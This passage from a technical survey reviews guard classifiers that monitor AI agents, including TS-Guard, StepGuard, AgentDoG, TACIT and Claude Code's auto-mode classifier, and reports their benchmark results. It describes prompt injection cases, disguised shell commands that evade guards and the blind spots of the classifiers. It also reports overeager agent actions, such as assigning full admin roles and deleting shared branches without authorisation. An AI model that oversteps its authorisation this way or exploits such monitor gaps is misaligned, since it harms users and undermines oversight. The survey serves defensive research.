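The strongest correlation, 0.79, was with a test of whether models can spot false statements in text generated from structured data. The correlation was 0.63 with a coding benchmark and only 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the ability to read structured data such as JSON, a text format that many tool calls use for named fields and values. A guard must work out which value belongs to which field before it can judge whether the value is dangerous.

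This is plausible, but there are very few models. If the calculation covered all 13 general models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.42 to 0.93 for the structured-data test and from about −0.52 to 0.59 for StrongREJECT, so a moderate positive correlation with StrongREJECT can't be ruled out. Four of the 13 models also belong to the Qwen3 family, so they provide less independent evidence than four unrelated models would.

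Even a precise correlation wouldn't identify the cause. In the structured-data test, a model checks a text against a set of facts, and several TraceSafe categories require similar checking. The correlation might reflect careful comparison or general ability more than skill with JSON. StrongREJECT measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it notices that another model has done something wrong. Its low correlation is a good reason not to choose a guard by how firmly it refuses, but it is weak evidence about whether training a guard on examples of jailbreaks would help.

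A better test would be to train two copies of the same guard, one with extra structured data and one without, and compare them on the same runs.

### Three causes of error

Chat guards could fail on agent runs because the format is unfamiliar, their categories don't cover the harm, or the evidence is spread over several steps. Each problem needs a different fix, although a single run can have all three.

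Chat guards are trained on conversations, while an agent's record contains commands, nested fields and text from several sources. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduces a tool-call guard named TS-Guard, attributes the difficulty of finding unsafe calls in such logs to their complexity and a shortage of labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues' results for Qwen3Guard suggest that how the run is formatted also affects accuracy. The 8B version, which received the run as one user message, had an average F1 of 41.1, while the 4B version, which received it as a request and a reply, scored 28.2. Model size may not explain the gap, since the 8B version caught slightly fewer faults than the 4B version on TraceSafe.

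Commands are also hard to screen because the same action can be written in many ways. In Yang's example, a script stores the delete command "rm" under the name "r" and then runs "r" on the whole disk. A guard looking for the usual command would miss it. AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands into a plainer form before it applies its rules. Yang tested it on 630 scenarios, including ordinary development work and dangerous or disguised commands. It gave the right verdict in 96.7% of them, and in about 93% of those with disguised shell commands. But Yang had already patched the rules and doesn't present this as a test on unseen cases. AgentTrust also relies mainly on rules, so the result shows that rewriting commands is useful but not how well a chat guard would perform.

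**Guards can miss harms that their categories don't name.** Yang argues that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete everything depends on the surrounding text, because none of its categories concerns whether an action can be undone. TraceSafe provides better evidence because Chen and colleagues tested the same guards on the same cases with and without definitions of the harms. With the definitions, Llama Guard 3's recall for leaked API keys rose from 35% to 82%, and Granite Guardian's recall for instructions planted in tool results rose from 9% to 85%. The format was the same both times, so the missing definitions must have caused much of the failure.

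The definitions did little for other faults. Llama Guard 3 caught 7% of calls to tools that don't exist, up from 6%. A guard can detect such a call only by comparing the tool's name with the list of available tools, and a definition doesn't teach it to do that. Adding definitions can also raise the false positive rate, which went from 1% to 14% for Granite Guardian.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave RePolicy 10 policies instead of 30. Its F1 fell by about 4.6 points on AgentHazard and 3.2 on OpenAgentSafety, but by no more than about one point on the other benchmarks. DynaGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard that accepts a developer's own rules, scored 89.4 on ATBench when it had the same policies as RePolicy. Qwen3Guard's 4B version, which uses its own fixed categories, scored 58.3. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard were also trained differently, so the policies may not account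 for the whole difference.

Evidence of harm may be spread over several steps. An agent might read a file of passwords, re-encode its contents, and send the result to a web address. Each step can be part of normal programming work. AgentTrust looks for seven such sequences in a fixed order, including this one, but it might miss a new combination.

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a more flexible check for agents that do scientific work, in which a monitor judges the whole chain of tool calls. It detected 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed, so the missing evidence was often available in the earlier steps. This result doesn't show how much a chat guard would gain from receiving the whole run. The chat guards in Jiang and colleagues' test received whole runs and still missed most of AgentHazard.

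The invoice payment involves all of these problems, so adding a category for payments to unverified accounts would help only if the guard also compared step 5 with step 6.

### Does a longer run make the guard less accurate?

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on TraceSafe stayed roughly level for runs up to about 22,000 characters, then rose for the longest runs. Models also did better on runs of 15 or more steps than on runs of five. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool definitions, which don't change during a run, make up most of a short record. As the run continues, the agent's behaviour makes up more of the text, and an unusual action may become easier to notice.

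Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, argue instead that only a few steps in a long run may show signs of danger, that the consequences may appear much later, and that individually safe steps can be dangerous in combination. A guard that reads one step at a time, or keeps only a short summary, may discard an early clue before its importance becomes clear.

Their system uses two copies of a language model. The Compressor, $C$, reads the whole run $\tau$, followed by 16 learned markers. Its internal states at those markers form a compact record $S$ of the evidence. The Reader, $R$, then receives both the original run and this record:

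$$S = C(\tau), \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma\big(w^\top h_{\text{end}}(R[\tau; S])\big).$$

Here $h_{\text{end}}$ is the Reader's internal state at the last position, $w$ is a set of learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into $\hat{p}$, the estimated probability that the run is unsafe. The Reader still needs the original text because compression loses details, such as the exact digits of an account number. Hong and colleagues keep the original weights of both copies fixed and train only the markers, some small added components and the final weights.

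Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary training of the same models on safety examples. TRACE was 4.9 to 13.2 percentage points more accurate on ASSEBench, another collection of agent records, but only 0.8 to 2.9 points more accurate on R-Judge. They attribute the smaller gain to R-Judge's shorter records, which contain less evidence to combine. This fits their argument, but the models with ordinary training were already about 90% accurate on R-Judge and had little room to improve.

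The TRACE paper's main evidence on length comes from LongSafety, a benchmark of multi-turn interactions. As the context grew, the safety rate of MAGE, a rival system, fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. MAGE updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so its decline may reflect its small memory more than a general effect of length, particularly since TRACE lost little on the same long contexts.

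The two papers measure different things. In TraceSafe, the altered step is always the last one, so a longer run adds more history but doesn't push the decisive action further back. Hong and colleagues study clues that appear early and matter later. A guard could easily do well on the first task and badly on the second.

TraceSafe's own results partly support both sides. Chen and colleagues found that models were best at detecting faults close to the end of the record. Tool descriptions come before the agent's actions, and instructions planted there were much harder to detect than those planted in tool results. Granite Guardian caught 20% of those in descriptions and 85% of those in results. Position may not be the only reason, since an instruction may also look more natural in a tool's description than in the data the tool returns.

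TraceSafe's improvement with length could also come from models flagging more runs as the record grows. The test has about 12 faulty runs for every harmless one, so flagging more of them would raise the simple average accuracy even if it also caused more false alarms. Longer runs may also involve different tasks and faults. To separate these effects, a researcher could place the same fault near the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical runs, repeat the test at several lengths, and report the rates of both missed faults and false alarms.

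The trajectories tested so far are also short. TraceSafe's 22,000 characters are roughly 5,500 tokens, and ATBench's runs average about 4,000 tokens. Yang puts a typical Claude Code session at more than 100,000 tokens.

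## Do guard classifiers trained on agent trajectories do better?

Training on agent trajectories helps guard classifiers most with detecting prompt injection, where guards trained on chat miss most attacks. In one test on individual tool calls from AgentDojo runs, Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of the unsafe calls, while TS-Guard, which was trained on labelled tool calls, caught 89%. The best small guards now match much larger general models on tests like this.

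The gains shrink on data that differs from the training set, and the trained guards still block a lot of harmless work. Most of the evidence comes from the guards' own developers.

### Labels for runs and labels for steps

Developers train a trajectory-level guard on complete runs, each with a single verdict. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, treats a run as unsafe if the agent behaves unsafely at any point, even if the final answer looks harmless. If $y_t$ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, the label for a run of $n$ steps is

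$$y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

A step-level guard needs a label for each $y_t$, and it receives only the request, the available tools and the run up to the proposed call. If a run is safe, every step in it must be safe, but one bad step is enough to make $y$ equal 1, so an unsafe run's label doesn't show which steps were bad. The invoice run from section 1 is unsafe, for example, but its searches at steps 2 and 4 were reasonable. Copying the run's label onto every step would train the guard to block inbox searches.

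Someone therefore has to find the step where the run went wrong. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that unsafe runs are rare in practice and expensive to write by hand for many tools and risks. Some steps are also hard for a person to judge. An agent that looks up a contact list on an attacker's orders has done no damage yet, but it may be preparing a theft.

### How TS-Bench labels tool calls

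*ToolSafe* reduced this work by applying labelling rules to agent runs on existing benchmarks. One of these, Agent Security Bench (ASB), already separates aggressive attack tools from milder ones. The resulting dataset, TS-Bench, has 2,193 labelled tool calls for training and 7,188 for testing. The test calls come from three sources.

| Source | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (malicious and harmless requests) | Call to a harmful tool for a malicious request | Any other call for that request | Any call for a harmless request |
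| ASB (prompt injections) | Call to an aggressive attack tool | Call to a milder attack tool | Call to a normal tool |
| AgentDojo (prompt injections) | Call for the attacker's task that changes something | – | Call for the user's task |

AgentDojo doesn't specify which tools belong to which task, so the team used GPT-4o to sort them. The team then left out calls that served the attacker without changing anything, because the effect of those calls was ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes from the data the preparatory steps where a guard could intervene earliest.

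The ASB labels depend only on which tool the agent calls, and about half of the attack tools have openly malicious names or descriptions. One is called "DestructiveMaintenance", and its description includes "without detection". A guard could score well by recognising these tools, without comparing the call with the user's request.

The training calls come from three of ASB's ten fields of work and from AgentAlign, another set of malicious and harmless requests. For the malicious AgentAlign requests, three language models voted on whether each call was unsafe or only controversial. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the selected labels.

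### How TS-Guard learns from three answers

TS-Guard is built on Qwen2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters. For each proposed call, it generates a short analysis and then three labels: whether the user's request is malicious, whether an attack caused the call, and how harmful the call is (0, 0.5 or 1). For the invoice payment, the correct labels would be no, yes and 1.

The team trained it by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each example, and each answer gets the reward

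$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathbf{1}[\hat h \neq h] + \mathbf{1}[\hat v \neq v] + \mathbf{1}[\hat y \neq y]\big),$$

where $h$, $v$ and $y$ are the correct answers to the three questions, the hats mark the model's answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. An answer with the right harm rating but the wrong cause earns only two thirds of the reward. In the team's comparison, rewarding all three answers produced fewer false positives than rewarding the harm rating alone.

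The next table counts controversial calls as unsafe. The false positive rates (FPR) follow from the published accuracy, recall and number of calls.

| Guard | AgentHarm recall | AgentHarm FPR | ASB recall | ASB FPR | AgentDojo recall | AgentDojo FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 81% | 18% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85% | 31% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 60% | 29% | 100% | 62% |
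| Qwen2.5, 7B (before training) | 90% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 99% | 78% |
| TS-Guard, 7B | 97% | 46% | 94% | 4% | 89% | 7% |

Before training, Qwen2.5 labelled nearly every call unsafe when given the same prompt as TS-Guard, so the training clearly improved its ability to tell safe calls from unsafe ones. The AgentDojo columns are the best evidence, because the training data contained no AgentDojo runs. The ASB result is weaker evidence, because the training and test calls share a source and a labelling rule.

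On AgentHarm, TS-Guard flagged 46% of the harmless calls. Llama Guard 3 missed more of the harmful calls but flagged far fewer harmless ones. The harm in AgentHarm starts with the user's request, which chat guards are trained to judge.

TS-Guard also rates many unsafe AgentDojo calls at only 0.5. If a developer blocked only the calls rated 1, recall would fall from 89% to 53%, and the false positive rate would be about 1%.

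### Feedback that lets the agent continue

When TS-Guard flags a call, ToolSafe's other component, TS-Flow, adds the guard's analysis and verdict to the agent's prompt. The agent can then propose a different call and continue the user's task. ToolSafe compares this approach with LlamaFirewall, which ends the run after a flag. The table shows results for an agent running GPT-4o, with utility measured under attack.

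| Protection | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | ASB attack success | ASB utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% | 82.3% | 12.5% |
| LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard | 1.0% | 20.8% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| TS-Flow with TS-Guard | 1.2% | 42.8% | 6.8% | 18.9% |

The ASB columns cover attacks placed directly in the user's message. Both set-ups stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks, but the agent completed twice as many tasks with feedback. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also ran PromptGuard 2, which could end some runs by itself.

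Feedback raised utility above the unguarded level because a hijacked agent often abandons the user's task. An agent running a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was harder to hijack, and 17.6% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a guard. TS-Flow reduced that to 1.8% but barely changed utility.

The content of the feedback also matters. When the Qwen2.5 agent received only the harm rating, 26.0% of ASB attacks planted in tool results succeeded, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. ToolSafe acknowledges as a limitation that an agent may still ignore the feedback.

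### StepGuard and its paired runs

The ToolSafe team had to label runs after the agents produced them. StepGen, a data generator by Zheng and colleagues, creates runs in which the location of the unsafe step is known from the start. It first picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and between 8 and 15 tools. A language model then plans a task with exactly one unsafe step and generates the run with simulated tool results.

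StepGen keeps everything before the unsafe step and generates two safe versions of the rest. It also generates a separate harmless run with the same tools. For the invoice example, the four runs might look like this.

| Version | Before the payment | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Steps 1–5 | Pays the new account |
| Refuse | Steps 1–5 | Declines to pay and explains why |
| Aware | Steps 1–5 | Points out the risk and pays the account on file |
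| Harmless reuse | A different task with no attack | Pays an account the user has specified |

The first three runs contain the same email with the same instruction planted in its small print, so a guard can tell them apart only by judging what the agent did in response. The fourth run keeps the guard from learning to treat every payment as dangerous.

StepGuard, the resulting guard, has 4 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 3,000 example verdicts, after which it classified 91.1% of unsafe items correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples, with extra weight on whichever class the guard was doing worse on:

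$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0).$$

Here $\Delta$ is accuracy on safe examples minus accuracy on unsafe ones, adjusted so that small gaps have no effect, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the extra weights raised accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered accuracy on unsafe examples from 88.3% to 86.4%. The guard therefore raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe examples. In live AgentDojo runs, the weights raised utility from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

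Zheng and colleagues compared average accuracy on three collections of whole runs and on the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench.

| Guard | Whole runs | Single tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 46.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 54.7% | 75.6% |
| AgentDoG, 4B | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard, 7B | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard, 4B | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B (general model) | 82.1% | 82.9% |
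| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 83.0% | 81.3% |

StepGuard is by far the best open guard on whole runs, where it matches GPT-5.4, but it leads TS-Guard by less than one point on single calls. The chat guards' single-call scores are inflated because most of the AgentDojo calls are safe, and a guard that flags almost nothing gets those right.

StepGuard is weaker when the user's request is malicious. On the AgentHarm calls, its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 82.2% for Llama Guard 3. Adding 1,000 training examples with harmful requests raised StepGuard's accuracy by 8.3 points, so the gap came mainly from missing training data. The main version of StepGuard wasn't trained on these examples.

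The GPT-5.4 comparison also depends on how the test was set up. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 69.8 on ATBench here but 96.8 in the RePolicy comparison in section 5, possibly because the prompt or the benchmark version differed. That gap is far larger than most of the differences between guards.

### What StepGuard does to a working agent

Zheng and colleagues also placed the guards around a live agent running Qwen3.6, a recent open model. AgentDyn, a newer test of defences against prompt injection, has more dynamic tasks than AgentDojo. The last column shows how many harmless AgentHarm tasks the agent completed.

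| Guard | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentHarm tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B (general model) | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the attack success rate by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, and lowered utility by 2.8 percentage points. It did much better on AgentDojo, where it stopped 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded and utility rose slightly. On AgentDyn, it stopped 56% of such attacks, and utility fell by 6.6 points.

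On AgentHarm, StepGuard cut the agent's score for carrying out malicious requests from 22.8 to 3.4. But the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell by 18 percentage points, a quarter of its rate without a guard. These harmless tasks resemble the malicious ones, so the drop should be smaller on everyday work.

A general Qwen3 model the same size as StepGuard halved the AgentDojo attack success rate, so StepGuard's training accounts for only part of its protection. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the guard.

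### Diagnosing a run with AgentDoG

AgentDoG classifies whole runs and can also separately identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm could follow. For the invoice run, these might be an injection in outside content, a failure to check a tool's output, and financial loss.

A developer can use this diagnosis to choose a remedy, such as filtering incoming email or requiring confirmation before payments. The list of sources also includes false or outdated information without any planted instruction, so it at least has a category for the version of the invoice attack that contains only a wrong account number.

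*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) still judges and diagnoses whole runs. Its developers added written reasons to the training data and trained the model first on examples, then by reinforcement learning.

Jiao and Anderson of the University of Toronto independently tested the first version of AgentDoG. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, so a guard can't score well by flagging everything. AgentDoG scored 92.7 on R-Judge and 81.4 on ASSEBench, but only 48.2 on AgentDojo runs and 43.3 on OpenAgentSafety. Its average over six benchmarks was 62.3, compared with 52.2 for Llama Guard 3. Training on agent records therefore helped mainly on some benchmarks.

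AgentDoG does worst when it has to judge a single call before the agent makes it. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it flagged 98.8% of unsafe items but also 73.5% of safe ones. It may have learned to flag any run that contains an attack, even when the agent's next action is harmless.

### Small classification heads and longer pipelines

Ant Group's SingGuard team trains a guard for single messages in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). The team trains a language model to write out an analysis of each message, then freezes the model. For faster checks, the model reads the message once, and small classifiers, called heads, check for risks using the model's internal state at the last token. Five heads check requests and two check replies, each for one type of risk, such as attempts to steal sensitive information. Developers can add a head for a new risk without retraining the rest.

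The team reports that its largest model, with 9 billion parameters, reaches an F1 of 96.4 on the team's own requests when it uses the heads, 98.2 on the team's own replies, and 91.2 on requests adapted from five public agent-security benchmarks. The published precision and recall imply that the false positive rate rose from about 5% on the team's own requests to 37% on the adapted ones. Ordinary traffic should trigger fewer false alarms than the benchmark requests, but the increase shows how much the result on the team's own requests depends on familiar data.

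SingGuard deliberately excludes risks that depend on earlier steps. It could detect a message that openly asks an agent to steal passwords, but probably not the invoice payment.

ShieldAgent and AGrail take nearly the opposite approach. They give a language model a series of reasoning and verification steps, often with a checklist of rules for the task. The ToolSafe team tested AGrail with GPT-4o and found that it raised F1 on AgentDojo calls only from 56.6 to 58.1, compared with asking GPT-4o directly. Each check took more than four times as long. ShieldAgent's developers hadn't released their code, so the team could only estimate its speed. (ShieldAgent-THU, which appears in some of these comparisons, is a different system.)

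### Detecting unsafe runs from internal states

Jiao and Anderson investigated whether guards miss unsafe actions because they don't detect the problem or because they detect it but their verdicts don't reflect it. They used pairs of TraceSafe runs that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In each pair, one description lacked information that the other included, which made that run unsafe by TraceSafe's definition. A guard that scored runs at random would give the unsafe run the higher score in half of the pairs.

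The three guards did no better than that. But Jiao and Anderson found a direction in the guards' internal states that ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. In general models, the figure reached 98%. The signal nearly disappeared when the missing information belonged to a tool the agent never called, so it wasn't simply a reaction to any incomplete description.

Faults like this are often barely harmful, as section 5 explained. The experiment shows that a model can represent a mismatch between a call and its tool without expressing it in a verdict, but not that the same direction would reveal a payment to an attacker. Jiao and Anderson also found that unsafe tool use and openly harmful content had nearly unrelated internal directions, so a guard that detects one well may miss the other.

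The paper's own guard, TACIT, is an activation probe. It passes an agent's whole run through a frozen language model and computes a weighted sum of the model's internal states, like Anthropic's probe in section 4, but it uses a single layer and gives one score for the run. With a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the probe has only 5,121 parameters to train. Another version of TACIT combines states from several layers.

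Unlike Anthropic's probe, TACIT reads the states of a separate open model and needs only the record of the agent's run, so it can check an agent built on a closed model. The OpenAgentSafety runs in the test, for example, came from other agents, some of which used GPT-4o.

The simple probe averaged a macro-F1 of 80.7 across six benchmarks, and the version with several layers averaged 86.2. Fully retraining the same Qwen3 model on the same data gave about 84, so the probe's advantage over released guards comes largely from its training data.

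### Results on unfamiliar data and tools

Jiao and Anderson trained TACIT on part of each benchmark, then tested it on the rest. To measure how much training on the same benchmark helped, they repeated the training six times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. The table shows macro-F1 for the version of TACIT with several layers. AgentDoG's scores are for the same full sets of runs as the "left out" column.

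| Benchmark | TACIT, benchmark included in training | TACIT, benchmark left out | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 | 61.1 |

TACIT's lead over AgentDoG shrank from about 24 points in the main test to less than 5. Each benchmark has its own policy and style, and a guard can learn both from a few thousand examples. A developer who trains a guard on runs from their own agent may get similar benefits, but a guard downloaded for an unfamiliar agent will probably score closer to the results in the middle column.

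AgentDoG has an advantage on ATBench because its developers generated the benchmark and the guard's training data with the same process. StepGen also uses ATBench's categories to select tools and risks. SingGuard's two main test sets come from nearly the same process as its training data, though the team used different prompts and removed near-copies.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether StepGuard depended on having seen similar risks or tools in training. They trained one version only on malicious requests and injections in outside content, then tested it on ATBench's six other sources of risk. It reached 74.9% accuracy, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight sources and well above the original Qwen3 model's 49.6%. They also removed training trajectories with tool descriptions very similar to those in the benchmarks, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.9%.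 Memorised tool descriptions therefore don't explain StepGuard's results, although moderately similar tools remained in the training data.

The most useful test compared StepGuard with AgentDoG and TS-Guard on 100 runs from a separate NVIDIA dataset. People inspected each run and labelled it by what the agent did. Half the runs were unsafe, and half of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent had resisted. StepGuard classified 82% of the runs correctly, compared with 57% for AgentDoG and 56% for TS-Guard, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for StepGuard's accuracy is about 73% to 88%. StepGuard wrongly flagged 24% of the safe runs. TS-Guard was at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it to judge single calls.

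StepGuard's developers chose and labelled these runs themselves. Some of these developers also belong to the Shanghai laboratory that produced AgentDoG and contributed to ToolSafe, so these comparisons are not fully independent. The results for StepGuard, TACIT and SingGuard all come from their own developers.

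## How well do classifiers work when they approve a coding agent's actions?

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. The traditional safeguard is to ask the developer before each risky action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a guard classifier instead checks each proposed tool call and decides whether to approve it.

In Anthropic's own study, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers clicking through approval prompts blocked 13.6%. Auto mode does much worse when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent may change. In an independent stress test built around such requests, it let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. Most of the other figures for auto mode come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, or from firms that worked with Anthropic.

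### Why developers stopped reading the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts.

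Many developers avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to allow any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic built auto mode mainly for these users. It launched as a research preview in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. In the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it lacked context about the user's systems.

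These classifiers are mainly meant to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes. In one overeager case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An honest mistake might be deleting a shared branch the agent believes is its own. Neither involves an attacker, and the agent's reasoning may look like ordinary problem-solving. The classifiers can also stop a tool call caused by a prompt injection.

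### One command, from proposal to verdict

A developer might tell Claude Code to "clean up my old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and copies can exist on both the developer's machine and a shared server. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them.

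Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules. If a narrow rule applies, such as permission to run one test command, Claude Code follows it without consulting the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

No rule covers this deletion, so Claude Code next checks whether the action is exempt. Reading a file is usually exempt, and so is editing a file inside the project folder, unless it is one of certain protected files. Anthropic exempts project edits because checking them would slow down routine coding and developers can review and reverse them with version control. Deleting branches on a server is neither a file read nor a project edit, so the command goes to the classifier.

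The classifier is a general language model with a long written policy in its prompt. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and its current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier works as a cascade. In the first stage, Anthropic instructs the model to err on the side of blocking, and the model outputs a single token, yes or no. Most commands pass this stage and run.

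If the first stage flags the command, the same model reads the same prompt again, except that the final instruction is now to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the prompt is unchanged, the system can reuse most of the computation. The model checks the command against the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. The system launched with more than twenty block rules, including rules against mass deletion, sending internal data outside, and disabling logs. The policy also requires the model to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should evaluate the script.

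Under the intent rules, an action is authorised only if the user asked for it or agreed to it. For example, "clean up my old branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion on the server, so the classifier should block the command. These rules are stricter than LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, which accepts actions related to the user's goal (section 3).

Claude Code then returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent might list the branches and ask which ones to delete. If the developer replies "delete old-login and old-search on the server", the classifier can treat the reply as approval because it names the action and its targets. According to Anthropic, a general permission such as "you can force-push" does not lift a block.

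After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. At launch, a run with no user present ended at that point. In the current version, the agent continues such a run without taking the blocked action.

### What the classifier reads, and what it can't know

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's prose or the tool results.

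Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the classifier has to judge the action itself and the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent trying to finish a task might otherwise write that a file is definitely its own, or that the user had implicitly approved its deletion.

Removing tool results from the classifier's input keeps out any instructions planted in them. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never receives that file, but it can still block the upload, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

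Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs on its collection of overeager actions. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier less accurate, possibly because a shorter record is easier to read. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

This design prevents the classifier from determining where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made the name up. It also can't look up who owns the job. In the invoice example, it would lack the email and the old account number, just as AlignmentCheck would (section 3).

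Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the destination can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak.

If a user sets a boundary such as "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions. But it rereads the boundary from the conversation at every check, so the boundary is lost if Claude Code drops that message when it condenses the history. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any boundary that must hold.

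### Scanning tool results and checking subagents

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate check scans them for prompt injections first. If a web page or a command's output looks suspicious, the check adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets the text through. The agent therefore doesn't lose information it may need when there is a false alarm, but an attacker's instruction also stays in the prompt. To succeed, the attacker has to make the agent ignore the warning and propose a tool call that the classifier will approve as safe and consistent with the user's request.

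A different problem arises when Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, another agent with its own prompt and record. The subagent's record begins with the main agent's instruction, where the user's message would normally be. If the main agent had decided on its own to delete the old branches, the subagent's record would make it look as if the user had requested the deletion.

Auto mode checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. If this check misses an unauthorised task, the later checks will compare the subagent's actions with the wrong instruction.

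Each of the subagent's tool calls goes through the same process as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and report in case something it read hijacked it partway through. A flag at this stage adds a warning to the report but doesn't withhold it, and can't undo anything the subagent has already done. Newer versions also check messages between agents.

### The March 2026 results

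Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | False positive rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false positives, but it also approved dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. These approvals account for more than half of the final misses on the overeager actions. After a false positive, the agent usually needs only one retry, so a rate of 0.4% is tolerable for most sessions, although the retries add up in a run with hundreds of checked calls.

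The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overeager actions, because Claude proposed these actions in employees' real sessions. But it is imprecise, because it is based on 9 misses out of 52 (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). The sample includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards. Any overeager actions too subtle for anyone to notice are therefore missing from the test, and the classifier might do worse on them.

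In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. One user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it took the user's approval of a similar action once before as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

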